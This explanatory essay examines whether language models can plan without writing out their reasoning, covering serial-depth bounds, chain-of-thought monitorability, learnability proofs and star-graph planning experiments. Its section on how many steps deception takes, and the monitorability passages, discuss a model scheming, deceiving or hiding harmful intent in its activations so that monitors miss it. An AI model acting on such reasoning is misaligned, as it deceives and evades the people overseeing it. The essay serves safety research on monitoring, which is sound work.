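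These figures are upper bounds because any circuit that computes the right function gives a valid bound, while finding the shallowest one is probably intractable. The bounds are also loose. Normalisation, which keeps the activations at a suitable scale, accounts for 82 of the 169 gates in a short-range layer, and much of it can run alongside other calculations. In work done at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Sheffield and colleagues used this and other savings to get a bound of 1,954 for the same model. Their circuit is more efficient, but their rules are also more generous, since they let a single gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers.

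Models are hard to compare by their depth bounds because the bounds are loose. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) applied an automatic calculator from Brown-Cohen and colleagues to the newer Gemma 4 models. The calculator gave a bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, which uses only about four billion of its 26 billion weights for each token, and 13,750 for the larger Gemma 4 31B. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had suggested, after trying the calculator on one design, that using only part of the weights probably makes a model shallower. The new figures don't refute this, because the true depth of either model could be far below its bound. On Gemma 3, the calculator gave results about 28 per cent higher than the hand calculations.

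### Deciding what counts as readable

The choice of readable points can change the result much more than the choice of circuit. DiffusionGemma is a version of Gemma 4 26B A4B that writes a whole block of tokens at once. It starts with random tokens and revises the block up to 48 times. After each round, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the tokens the model considers likely there. Engels and colleagues calculated a bound of 23,571 if these intermediate states count as readable, which is 1.1 times the bound for the ordinary model. If they don't, the bound is 608,016, which is 28.6 times the ordinary model's. The higher figure assumes all 48 rounds, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would lower the bound to roughly 150,000 to 200,000.

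To find out whether the intermediate states are readable, Engels and colleagues restricted the blends to a few likely tokens. Performance on tests of programming, mathematics and science did not change when they kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position, or only those with a probability above 3 per cent, so the model did not need the unlikely tokens for these tasks. On 800 prompts from real users, the tokens above the threshold were mostly guesses at the final text, matching or resembling tokens that ended up at the same position or close by. This is good evidence that people can interpret most of what DiffusionGemma passes between rounds. Engels and colleagues caution that this result may not hold for later models, especially after a lot of reinforcement learning. Reading these states also doesn't reveal how the model gets from one to the next, which is harder to follow when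 every token in the block can change at once.

Sheffield and colleagues nevertheless classify DiffusionGemma as having high depth. Their rule depends on how developers build and train a model, and not on what people later manage to read in its internal states. A point in the computation counts as readable if it meets these conditions:

- The model first learned what to output there by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
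- Its possible outputs there are limited to tokens that got their meaning from this training.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat those tokens as some other kind of data.

Training must also not send gradients back through the point, since that would adjust the outputs to suit later layers instead of human readers. The rule excludes blends of tokens because they do not appear in the human text the model was trained on. It also excludes new tokens that developers add for the model's own use.

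A company can apply this rule before training, while it can still choose a different design. But a chain of thought that becomes garbled during ordinary reinforcement learning still counts as readable, so a low score doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the text. A high score can also mislead. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, a repeated normalisation procedure adds 12,200 gates to the depth, although each use handles only 16 numbers and involves no learned weights. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their measure.

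They find that the depth of open models has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights in use, and that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. If current trends in computing power continue, they expect depth to grow by about 22 per cent a year, doubling every three to four years. Switching to models that reason in activations could increase depth by much more at once.

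### What the upper bounds rule out

An upper bound suits this argument because the concern is how much a network might do without writing anything down. The bound follows from the network's design alone, so it holds for every setting of the weights. Supporters of the view therefore don't have to predict which procedure training will find, whereas the arguments from universal approximation and from compactness both depend on such a prediction. A lower bound would offer no reassurance, because it would show only that a network does at least a certain amount of serial computation.

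But showing that a model must write down part of a plan requires a lower bound on the task as well as an upper bound on the network. The lower bound must prove that no shallower computation produces the plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result about planning when actions have uncertain outcomes. If standard conjectures hold, circuits of reasonable size and logarithmic depth cannot solve this problem in general. Like the TC0 bounds, the result concerns inputs that grow without limit, so it gives no number to compare with 4,490.

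A depth of 4,490 gates is enough for 1,122 rounds of the maze search described earlier. Each round is four gates deep. One gate checks whether a neighbouring square is already within reach of the goal and the passage to it is open, and three more combine the results for the square and its four neighbours. A 5×5 maze takes 24 rounds, or a depth of 96 gates.

A real transformer with 26 layers probably can't search nearly that far, because most of its gates are used for fixed sums and normalisation. For comparison, the construction by Merrill and Sabharwal needs 26 layers to find paths among 16 vertices. The bound doesn't show where between these figures the true limit lies, so it cannot establish on its own that a plan of 50 or even 500 steps must appear in the text.

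Opaque serial depth also limits only the length of unwritten reasoning, not its content. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even on a hard task, the text might contain only harmless-looking steps while the reasoning that would reveal a bad intention stays in the activations. A model that writes a long program may have to write down many intermediate results, but that doesn't mean it has to write down what the program is for.

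### How many steps deception takes

A harmful plan might also be short enough for a single pass. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe harms would need difficult reasoning, especially harms that involve planning ahead and escaping detection. They concede that this is an open question and that some dangerous actions need little reasoning, particularly once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks. Sheffield and colleagues expect some harmful projects, such as plotting to disempower humanity, to be long because a model would have to develop a strategy and keep revising it. They hope this is true of many dangerous actions, but accept that a model could do some harm without a long project.

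People debated the same question online when GPT-4 was a leading model. One participant doubted that a language model could learn to reason deceptively within a forward pass. The model would have to reason that appearing good now would let it seize power later, that power would let it get what it wanted, and that it should therefore predict a particular next word. The sceptic argued that a transformer that cannot multiply long numbers in one pass could hardly do this, especially since multiplication helps much more directly with predicting text. Another participant replied that the deceptive reasoning takes only about six steps and is therefore much shallower than multiplying two five-digit numbers. They added that GPT-4 could already continue a conversation in which one person deceives another, without first writing out the deceiver's reasons.

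The sceptic's comparison with multiplication fails as an argument about depth. Longer numbers need more additions, but a circuit can do them in parallel, and multiplication is in TC0. GPT-4's mistakes with five-digit numbers are therefore better evidence about what the model had learned than about what its depth allowed. The point about incentives is stronger. A network might be deep enough for six steps of deceptive reasoning and still never learn them, because they do not help it predict text.

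The conversation example does not settle the matter either. It suggests that a single pass can represent something about a deceiver's aims, but a model may also continue a lie because it has seen many similar ones. And predicting what a deceptive character will say is different from deceiving someone to achieve one's own goal.

The number of steps an argument takes in English is also a poor guide to the depth needed to compute it. "If I seem trustworthy, I will have more power later" is one sentence, but working out whether it is true in a particular situation may take a long calculation. A deceiver also has to judge the risk of discovery and keep its story consistent, and some of this work recurs with every action. The decision to deceive could therefore fit into one pass even if carrying out a long deception could not. Monitors would then have more chances to notice the execution than the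 decision.

A network may also produce a harmful response without reasoning at the time. If training has stored the response as a rule, the network can apply it directly, as the table in the two-by-two maze returns its moves without searching. A limit on opaque serial depth does not prevent such responses.

Another participant suggested that language-model agents might become powerful overall while their individual forward passes remained too weak for any non-trivial reasoning about consequences. Most fears of hidden scheming would then not apply, provided that the text they produced had no hidden meaning. Whether this is true of models is an empirical question, and the answer can change from one generation to the next.

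### Harder problems without written reasoning

Recent tests suggest that models are becoming able to do more in a single pass. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, and that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some of these properties are weakening "faster than we anticipated". According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

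Greater depth may be part of the explanation. Sheffield and colleagues mention reports that Astra may be a looped transformer, which runs some or all of its layers several times before it writes a token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that Astra's computation is less than twice as deep as GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, if those were somewhat shallower than GPT-4. But the time a student needs doesn't measure serial depth, so we can't tell from the jump from six minutes to 40 how much deeper the model is.

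Better pretraining can also improve a model's reasoning without a chain of thought. During pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A perplexity of eight corresponds to choosing among eight equally likely tokens. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that lower perplexity improves reasoning without a chain of thought, as do some changes in architecture. The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity and better reasoning of this kind are strongly correlated.

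Longer or better pretraining of the same design does not change its opaque serial depth. If the model then solves harder problems without writing out its reasoning, earlier versions were not fully using the depth they had. How close models get to the limit set by this depth depends on what they can learn from their training data.

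## The view that planning cannot be learned from a feasible amount of data

Even a network deep enough to plan has to learn to do so, and some people argue that this would take more examples than anyone could collect. The standard bounds of learning theory do require enormous amounts of data for large networks. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) goes further, presenting a proof that no method of learning from data can produce human-like thought in a realistic amount of time. It also counts planning among the abilities that nobody knows how to build.

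Learning can be infeasible because the learner needs too many examples, or because finding a rule that fits them takes too long. Proponents of this view often treat these two obstacles as the same.

### A maze solver from 111,000 mazes

The usual framework for working out how many examples a learner needs is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner receives N independent examples from some distribution and chooses a rule from a fixed class. The rule should err on at most a fraction ε of new examples from the same distribution. Because the N examples may be unrepresentative, the learner is allowed to fail with probability at most δ.

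Suppose the class consists of all computer programs of up to 1,600 bits, the rough length given earlier for a program that searches mazes. There are fewer than 2¹⁶⁰¹ of them. A program that fails on more than 1 per cent of mazes has a chance of less than 0.99^N of solving N random ones. The chance that any such program solves them all is therefore less than

2¹⁶⁰¹ × 0.99^N.

With N = 111,000, this is below 1 per cent. So if a learner finds a program of this length that solves 111,000 random mazes, we can be 99 per cent confident that the program solves at least 99 per cent of mazes from the same source. For 5×5 mazes, the training data would include about one in ten million of the possible layouts. The guarantee covers only the program's answers, so the program might produce them by filling dead ends instead of searching.

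A short planning program therefore needs few examples. But the calculation does not show how a learner could find the program, and trying every program of this length would take about 10⁴⁸² attempts.

### VC dimension and large networks

When a network's weights can be any real numbers, the class contains infinitely many rules, so counting them doesn't work. Learning theorists instead use the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "yes if x is at least t" can label a single point either way, but they can't label the smaller of two points "yes" and the larger "no". Their VC dimension is therefore 1, even though t can take infinitely many values.

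If a class has VC dimension d, then

N ≥ C(d + log(1/δ))/ε²

examples are enough, where C is a fixed constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class then has an error rate on the examples that is within ε of its error rate on new ones. This holds for every distribution. Apart from the constant, no better bound of this kind is possible, since some distributions do require on the order of d/ε² examples.

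A network that answers yes or no and has 100 billion 16-bit weights has 2^(1.6 trillion) possible settings. It needs a different setting for each of the 2^d ways to label d inputs, so d is at most 1.6 trillion. If d is close to this limit and C is 1, reducing ε to 1 per cent takes 1.6 × 10¹⁶ examples, about a thousand times the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train its language model Llama 3 in 2024.

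Such numbers are poor predictors of what networks learn. The image-recognition network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained in 2012 had about 60 million weights. At 32 bits per weight, the same calculation allows a VC dimension of 1.9 billion, which requires 190 billion training images even with ε at 10 per cent. They trained the network on 1.2 million images, and for more than 80 per cent of new images, its top five guesses from 1,000 possible labels included the right one.

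The bound requires so much data because it has to hold for every distribution, including the worst. If photographs are labelled by coin toss, a network with enough units can fit all those labels exactly and still be wrong about half of the new photographs. Because the bound covers this case, it guarantees nothing until the examples outnumber what the network can memorise. It does not take into account that in real data the label depends on what the photograph shows, and the right move in a maze depends on the walls.

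The bound also gives a number of examples that is always sufficient, but fewer may be enough. To use it as an argument against learning to plan, someone would have to show that planning tasks are among the distributions that need that many. The maze calculation suggests that at least some planning tasks don't.

### Finite sample complexity for fixed networks

For some classes of rules, no finite number of examples is enough for learning under every distribution. This can be true even of a class with only one adjustable number. Rules of the form "yes if sin(ax) > 0", where a is adjustable, have infinite VC dimension because, for however many suitably chosen points, some value of a produces any given labelling.

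*Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure* (Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) proves that the standard network designs have finite VC dimension. An o-minimal structure is a collection of sets in which every set on the number line consists of finitely many points and intervals. This rules out the sine wave, which crosses zero infinitely often, but allows addition, multiplication, exponentials and max(0, z). Combining allowed operations gives another allowed operation, so a network built from them stays within the structure and therefore has finite VC dimension.

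For yes-or-no questions, a theorem shows that N ≥ C(K + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough, where K depends on the architecture but not on the data or the size of the weights. The theorem covers plain networks, image networks, graph networks and transformers with a fixed text length. It covers recurrent networks only if they run for a fixed number of steps.

This refutes the claim that a fixed transformer cannot learn a planner's policy from any finite amount of data. If some setting of the weights reproduces the policy, the best-fitting weights will come close to it given enough examples. But the number of examples needed may be far too large in practice. Kratsios and colleagues do not calculate K for particular networks, and they point out that finite sample complexity is too coarse to distinguish between standard architectures.

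Their theorem also assumes that the best-fitting weights have been found, and does not cover how to find them efficiently. As explained earlier, finding them is NP-hard in general, so a network could have plenty of data and still not learn.

### Parity from 110 examples

Parity shows how much the number of examples needed to identify a rule can differ from the computation needed to find it. Suppose the target is the parity of an unknown subset of 100 bits, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ candidates. A wrong candidate agrees with each random example half the time, so after 110 examples the chance that any wrong candidate still fits is at most 2¹⁰⁰/2¹¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Finding the right candidate is also quick, because each example is a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving such equations, takes roughly a million steps.

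Gradient descent works from averages over examples and cannot solve the equations one by one. For a typical subset of 100 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the subset is only on the order of 2⁻⁵⁰ of the gradient's usual size. Random variation between examples hides it unless each step averages over roughly 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) examples. The amount of data needed to learn parity therefore depends almost entirely on the learning method. Gaussian elimination breaks down if even a small fraction of the labels are wrong, and nobody knows a fast method for that case.

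### Sensitivity at random initialisation

The argument about averages assumes that the learner doesn't know which bits matter, so it doesn't explain why transformers also fail to learn the parity of all the bits. The theorem about random initial weights in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, mentioned earlier, offers an explanation. It concerns a function's sensitivity on an input, which is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. The parity of N bits has sensitivity N on every input, while majority has sensitivity zero on most inputs because a single bit can change the result only when the vote is nearly tied.

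One bit among many usually has little effect on a transformer's output. Layer normalisation can magnify the effect if it divides by a very small number, but this happens for only a tiny share of weight settings. For a transformer with L layers, D activations at each position and random weights, the paper proves that there are almost surely at least

N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

inputs with sensitivity zero, once N is large enough. Parity has no such inputs, so a random choice of weights has probability zero of computing it at every length. This is a real bias of transformers, since a function that gives each input a random answer has no inputs of sensitivity zero about 37 per cent of the time.

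The proof covers only random weights, and training changes them. The paper gives reasons to think training rarely reaches functions that take up so little of the weight space, and its experiments show that trained transformers still tend towards low sensitivity. It does not prove that gradient descent can never learn parity.

The theorem also applies only to long inputs. With D = 768 and L = 12, the formula gives about N²⁷ inputs, which is more than the total number of inputs until N is about 200, so the theorem cannot hold for that network on shorter strings. Transformers reliably learn to report the first bit of a string at moderate lengths, even though the theorem implies that they cannot learn this for long enough strings.

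The paper's theorem about sensitivity sets to zero the small constant that layer normalisation usually includes to prevent division by zero. Another result in the paper shows that with a positive constant and a fixed margin between "yes" and "no", a transformer of fixed size fails on long enough inputs at every function whose answer ever varies. This includes majority, which transformers learn well at ordinary lengths.

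### Pause tokens and hints

Parity becomes learnable when the training data include some of the intermediate steps. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of 20 to 300 bits. In some runs, they followed the input with one pause token (a meaningless filler symbol) per bit. Like the blank tokens described earlier, pause tokens serve as workspace. Each can attend to the whole input, whereas only the last position can do so in an ordinary language model.

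London and Kanade prove that constant-depth transformers with polynomially many pause tokens and logarithmic precision can compute everything in TC0, including parity. But when they trained their networks on the final answer alone, none did better than guessing at any length, with or without pause tokens.

They then added hints by requiring the network to predict, at the jth pause token, whether the input contains at least j ones. With these hints, the transformer learned parity. The hints supply most of the procedure, since the threshold circuit described earlier computes parity from the same values.

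Two comparisons, averaged over three seeds like the main result, help show what the pause tokens contributed. An ordinary transformer without pause tokens, given the running parity of the bits as a hint at each position, fell to chance accuracy by 100 bits. A transformer that could attend to later tokens and received the same hints as the main version, but no pause tokens, stayed nearly perfect up to about 200 bits, and the version with pause tokens did even better.

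These experiments show that whether a function can be learned can depend on whether the data include the steps for computing it. They don't show that pause tokens alone make parity learnable. An estimate of the data needed to learn planning would likewise have to specify whether the examples contain only finished plans or also the reasoning behind them.

### Dr. Ingenia's problem

Van Rooij and colleagues try to avoid such details by considering the best case. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from data and can use any learning method, present or future. The data contain no errors, and a program that behaves as people do is certain to exist. They call the engineer's task AI-by-Learning and define it as follows:

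- D is a distribution over pairs (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a person might do in it. Situations are strings of n bits.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that are human-like in situation s.
- K is the maximum length of the program.

The engineer can draw as many samples from D as time allows and has to find a program A, no longer than K, such that

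Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human-like, so the program only has to beat chance by ε(n). The method may also fail most of the time, as long as it succeeds with probability at least δ(n). ε(n) and δ(n) can be as small as 1 divided by a fixed power of n. For example, if situations have 100 bits, one of the two possible behaviours is human-like, and ε(n) = 1/n², a program that is right 50.01 per cent of the time is good enough.

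To show that even this is too hard, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Given samples (x, y), where y is a single bit, the task is to determine which of two cases holds. Either some efficient program of length at most k always predicts y from x, or no program of that length predicts y noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Cryptography suggests why this is difficult. Bits from a good cipher look random to anyone without the key, although a short program that contains the key predicts them perfectly. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard.

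The proof about AI-by-Learning then works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some fast method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, and run M on the samples many times.
3. Test every program that M produces on fresh samples and keep the best one.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

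If a perfect program exists, M will produce a program that beats chance in at least some runs. If no program of the permitted length can beat chance, M cannot find one. The procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Most complexity theorists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms, even randomised ones. If they are right, this is impossible, so M does not exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

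They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that differs greatly from people, however impressive it appears. They apply the argument to separate abilities, such as reasoning and problem-solving, as well as to the whole mind. They argue that if engineers could build these abilities one by one and put them together, that would itself be a fast way to solve AI-by-Learning.

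### Human behaviour and arbitrary data

The mistake is in the second step. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that the meaning of D changes during the argument. At first, D is the distribution of human behaviour, and M only has to learn from that. In the proof, M receives data from an arbitrary instance of Perfect-vs-Chance, which may look nothing like human behaviour. A method that works on human data may fail on data from a cipher, so the procedure in the proof may fail, and there is no contradiction.

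The appendix to the original paper requires M to work "regardless of the distribution". The proof works with that requirement, but the theorem then means that no fast method can learn every function that a short, efficient program computes. As Guerzhoy notes, learning theorists have known since Valiant's work in 1984 that some functions are not learnable in this sense. The theorem does not show whether human behaviour is one of them.

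Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would apply equally to tasks that networks can already learn. Nothing in it is specific to human thought, so one could replace "human-like AI" with "recognising the images in ImageNet", the collection used to train the 2012 network described above. The same steps would then prove that learning to recognise those images is intractable, which is plainly false. One could also substitute solving mazes, yet DT-Net learned to solve all the test mazes of the kind it had trained on.

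A defender could reply that ImageNet is a task of fixed size, while the theorem concerns situations of growing complexity. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that simple situations may be manageable. But people also deal only with situations of limited size, and the theorem doesn't specify the size at which learning becomes infeasible. To support the reply, a defender would need to estimate how much data is required for situations as complex as those people handle.

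Applying complexity theory to one particular distribution raises a further difficulty. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that a suitable program exists. If a single program works for human situations of every length, then a method that ignores the data and prints that program solves the problem immediately. This doesn't help Dr. Ingenia, who doesn't know which program to print. But it means that finding a program for human behaviour alone cannot be intractable in the formal sense, because intractability is a property of a whole family of problems and Dr. Ingenia has only one to solve.

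### Attempts to repair the proof

Guerzhoy considers how someone might repair the argument and finds several obstacles. A proof about human behaviour would need a mathematical definition of it, which nobody has. We know that both the behaviour and its inputs are far from arbitrary. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and natural images have a layered structure.

Learning methods also have inductive biases, meaning they favour some functions over others. Convolutional networks, the usual design for images, are easy to train on photographs because their biases suit photographs. No method is best on all possible data, but one can still be good on the data we have. A proof of impossibility would have to show that no feasible method has biases that suit human behaviour.

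A more promising repair relies on people's ability to carry out algorithms. If they can carry out any algorithm, then human behaviour includes functions that are hard to learn from their inputs and outputs. Guerzhoy replies that people have little working memory and do long calculations on paper. Learning may become much easier if the data include what they write down, as it did for parity when the transformers received hints. The task may therefore be hard only because these intermediate steps have been removed from the data. As an extreme case, nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key that is missing from the data, but this is little evidence about whether thinking can be learned. The algorithms that people follow may also be mostly known ones, and the data could include their code.

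Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that learning human-like thought is feasible, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable. The reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the original paper.

Van Rooij and Guest also make an argument that doesn't depend on the theorem, about whether a model that predicts human behaviour also explains it. A news item from Radboud University, where van Rooij works, compares AI models to tide tables, which predicted ebb and flood long before anyone knew what causes the tides. The argument doesn't repair the proof, and a system could plan well without revealing anything about how people plan.

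### Beating chance

Van Rooij and colleagues also apply the theorem to existing systems and infer that, because fast methods produced them, these systems must fail even the low standard in the definition of AI-by-Learning. But that standard is very easy to meet in many situations. Suppose the situation is an everyday question and the behaviour is a 100-character reply. Almost all strings of 100 characters are gibberish, so a random reply has practically no chance of being human-like. A language model that gives a sensible answer one time in ten beats chance by nearly ten percentage points. Strictly, the definition is about what happens as n grows, so no finite set of results could show that a system meets or fails it.

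Van Rooij and colleagues add that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. They cite studies in which stricter tests revealed differences between AI systems and people that looser tests had missed. These studies are good evidence that the tested systems differ from people, but they don't show that the differences arise because learning is intractable. A system can also plan without being human-like. A chess program, for example, plans by the definition used here, although no person could follow its method for choosing moves.

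NP-hardness is a worst-case property. In practice, many of the instances people care about have turned out to be manageable, while those that cryptographers design to be hard have mostly stayed hard. If P equalled NP, every problem whose solutions are easy to check would also be easy to solve. The Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) observes that AI and other advances have delivered most of the practical benefits people expected from P = NP, while encryption remains secure. Perfect-vs-Chance includes instances of the kind cryptographers design, and nobody has shown that learning to plan requires solving them.

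### Five kinds of sceptical argument

The dispute illustrates a wider pattern. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, classifies well-known arguments against language models by the kind of limit they involve. Each denies that such models can produce language at a human level, for one of these reasons:

- **No computer could do it.** The physicist Roger Penrose argues this from Gödel's theorems, which show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.
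- **It would take too much computation.** The philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument rests on the frame problem, which is to work out what an action changes and what it leaves alone. In general, this is intractable.
- **A model could not learn it from a feasible amount of data.** The argument of van Rooij and colleagues belongs here.
- **Language models cannot represent it.** Some critics compare them to n-gram models, which predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words and cannot add numbers of arbitrary length.
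- **It is not a computational process at all,** so asking whether a model can compute it is a category error.

Guerzhoy finds that a surprisingly large number of the arguments are ultimately about learnability, including some that appear to be about what models can represent or compute. Even the arguments that can be stated precisely are far from proven. In many cases, cognitive science is not yet advanced enough to establish the premises, or the relevant theorems cover only the worst case.

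The finding depends partly on how the taxonomy sorts unclear cases. Guerzhoy by default treats a critic's claim that models lack some mechanism as a claim about learnability, because universal approximation suggests that a large enough network could represent the mechanism. This is reasonable for networks of unlimited size, but a particular transformer may be too shallow to carry out a long procedure in one pass, in which case the obstacle is what it can represent. Some arguments that the taxonomy counts as claims about learnability may therefore be partly about depth.

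Guerzhoy also raises an objection from evolution. If physical processes cannot feasibly produce a system with human-level language, then the appearance of people was an exponentially unlikely accident, unless P = NP. Guerzhoy thinks it is more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP than to accept such an accident. A simpler response is to reject the premise, because evolution did produce people, which suggests that this problem is tractable. This doesn't show that training on text will succeed, since evolution had billions of years and did not learn from a fixed set of examples.

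The argument in the taxonomy that bears most directly on planning comes from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. He holds that human-level ability requires a world model, which predicts how a situation will develop and what actions will lead to. Guerzhoy reads him as also holding that language models lack one. Planning requires predicting the outcomes of actions, so if no language model had a world model, none could plan. We can't determine whether they all lack one from a VC bound or an NP-hardness result, because both cover far more than the networks and data that people use.

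## Whether training finds the planning procedures a network could represent

General bounds cannot show whether training will produce a planner, so researchers have trained networks on small planning problems to see when training succeeds. The evidence so far is mixed. Gradient descent fails on parity, which networks can easily represent, but the relational networks of Mao and colleagues learned good policies at about the predicted depth. The star graph, a simple task, allows a closer comparison because three research groups have trained transformers on it or on similar graphs, with very different results.

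### Three branches

A star graph has a start node from which several branches of equal length extend. This one has three branches:

```
    4 — 9 — 2
   /
  7 — 1 — 5 — 8
   \
    3 — 6 — 0
```

Suppose the start is 7 and the target is 8. The network receives the nine edges in random order (5–8, 7–3, 9–2, 1–5 and so on), followed by the start and the target. It has to output the first node after 7 on the path to 8, which is 1. Each graph has new random labels, so memorising earlier graphs doesn't help.

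Nodes 4, 1 and 3 can't be told apart near the start, since each is joined to 7 and to one node further out. A network that picks among them at random is right a third of the time. The easiest method is to work back from the target. Node 8 appears in only one edge, which leads to 5. The other edge at 5 leads to 1, and the other edge at 1 leads to 7, so 1 is the right first move. This takes three look-ups, each using the result of the one before.

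Adding a node to every branch adds one look-up, so branch length sets the number of look-ups. A network that must answer immediately has to do them all within one forward pass. This is latent planning, which means planning in the network's activations without writing anything out. Branches of two nodes don't test it, because the target's only neighbour is already the answer.

### Learning to copy the path

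Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) introduced the task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. They trained several networks, including a pretrained GPT-2, to write the whole path from start to target. Each network trained on 200,000 graphs of a single shape and learned to reproduce the training paths perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, it chose the right branch about as often as random guessing would.

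Bachmann and Nagarajan blame the usual way of training language models, in which the network receives the correct earlier nodes as input while it learns to predict each node. Given 7 and 1, it can predict 5 by finding the other edge at 1, without using the target. This look-up works for every node except the first. They call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. When they gave the trained networks a randomly chosen first node, nearly all of them followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the target.

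Once the network has learned the cheat, it can learn to plan only from predicting the first node, and partial progress doesn't improve that prediction. A network that correctly traces 8 back to 5 and then goes wrong does no better than one that guesses. If there were ten possible operations for each step and only one was right, training would have to find the one correct combination among 1,000 for three steps, or among a million for six. Under certain assumptions, Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that the time needed to learn from the first node alone grows exponentially with the number of steps. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) adds that, after a network has perfected the cheat, learning the correct path is at least as hard as learning parity.

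In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) proves that a transformer can solve the task, so the failure does not come from a limit on what transformers can represent. Bachmann and Nagarajan also found that their networks learned much better when they had to write the path backwards from the target, since each node can then be found from the previous one with a single look-up.

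Changing what the network has to predict can also help. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) found the same failure with ordinary next-token training, but a network also trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved the five-branch graphs perfectly. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), small transformers trained to predict two tokens at a time learned to reason backwards from the target.

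### Easy cases among the hard ones

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) kept the usual aim of predicting only the next node on a path from a start to a goal, and changed the training data instead. They trained six-layer transformers on graphs of up to 41 nodes, including star graphs and more complex ones. They measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of search steps needed to distinguish the right path from the wrong ones.

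In graphs with randomly placed edges, the lookahead is usually one or two, and longer lookaheads are exponentially rarer. A network trained on these graphs did badly at longer lookaheads, even those that had occurred in training. Saparov and colleagues then built a balanced training set in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common and simple rules of thumb did not work. The network trained on this set was almost perfect in every test, so it could plan at least 15 steps ahead in one forward pass.

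Their analysis of the network suggests how it did this with six layers. For each node, the network keeps a set of other nodes reachable from that node, and each layer merges these sets. The distance covered can therefore double at each layer, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction.

A network trained on lookaheads up to 12 also handled 13 and 14, but nothing longer. As the graphs grew, fewer training runs learned the task, and larger networks were no more reliable. Letting the network write out its search made the task easier to learn, but the network still had difficulty with larger graphs.

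### Training at a single depth

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) asked whether a network can learn to plan several steps ahead without easier problems to build on. They trained each network on star graphs with a single branch length and number of branches, and the only correct output was the first node. Since the network never received part of the path, it could not use the Clever Hans cheat.

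Guessing is right more often when there are fewer branches, so they convert accuracy into a skill score. With k branches,

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

Skill is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect play scores 1. An accuracy of 70 per cent therefore gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. The experiments used 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches, and a model counted as able to plan at a given depth if it beat chance for at least one of these numbers. Beating chance meant getting a result that guessing would match at most once in 100,000 tests.

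| Model | Training graphs per setting | Greatest number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million weights | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | None (three examples in the prompt) | 7 |

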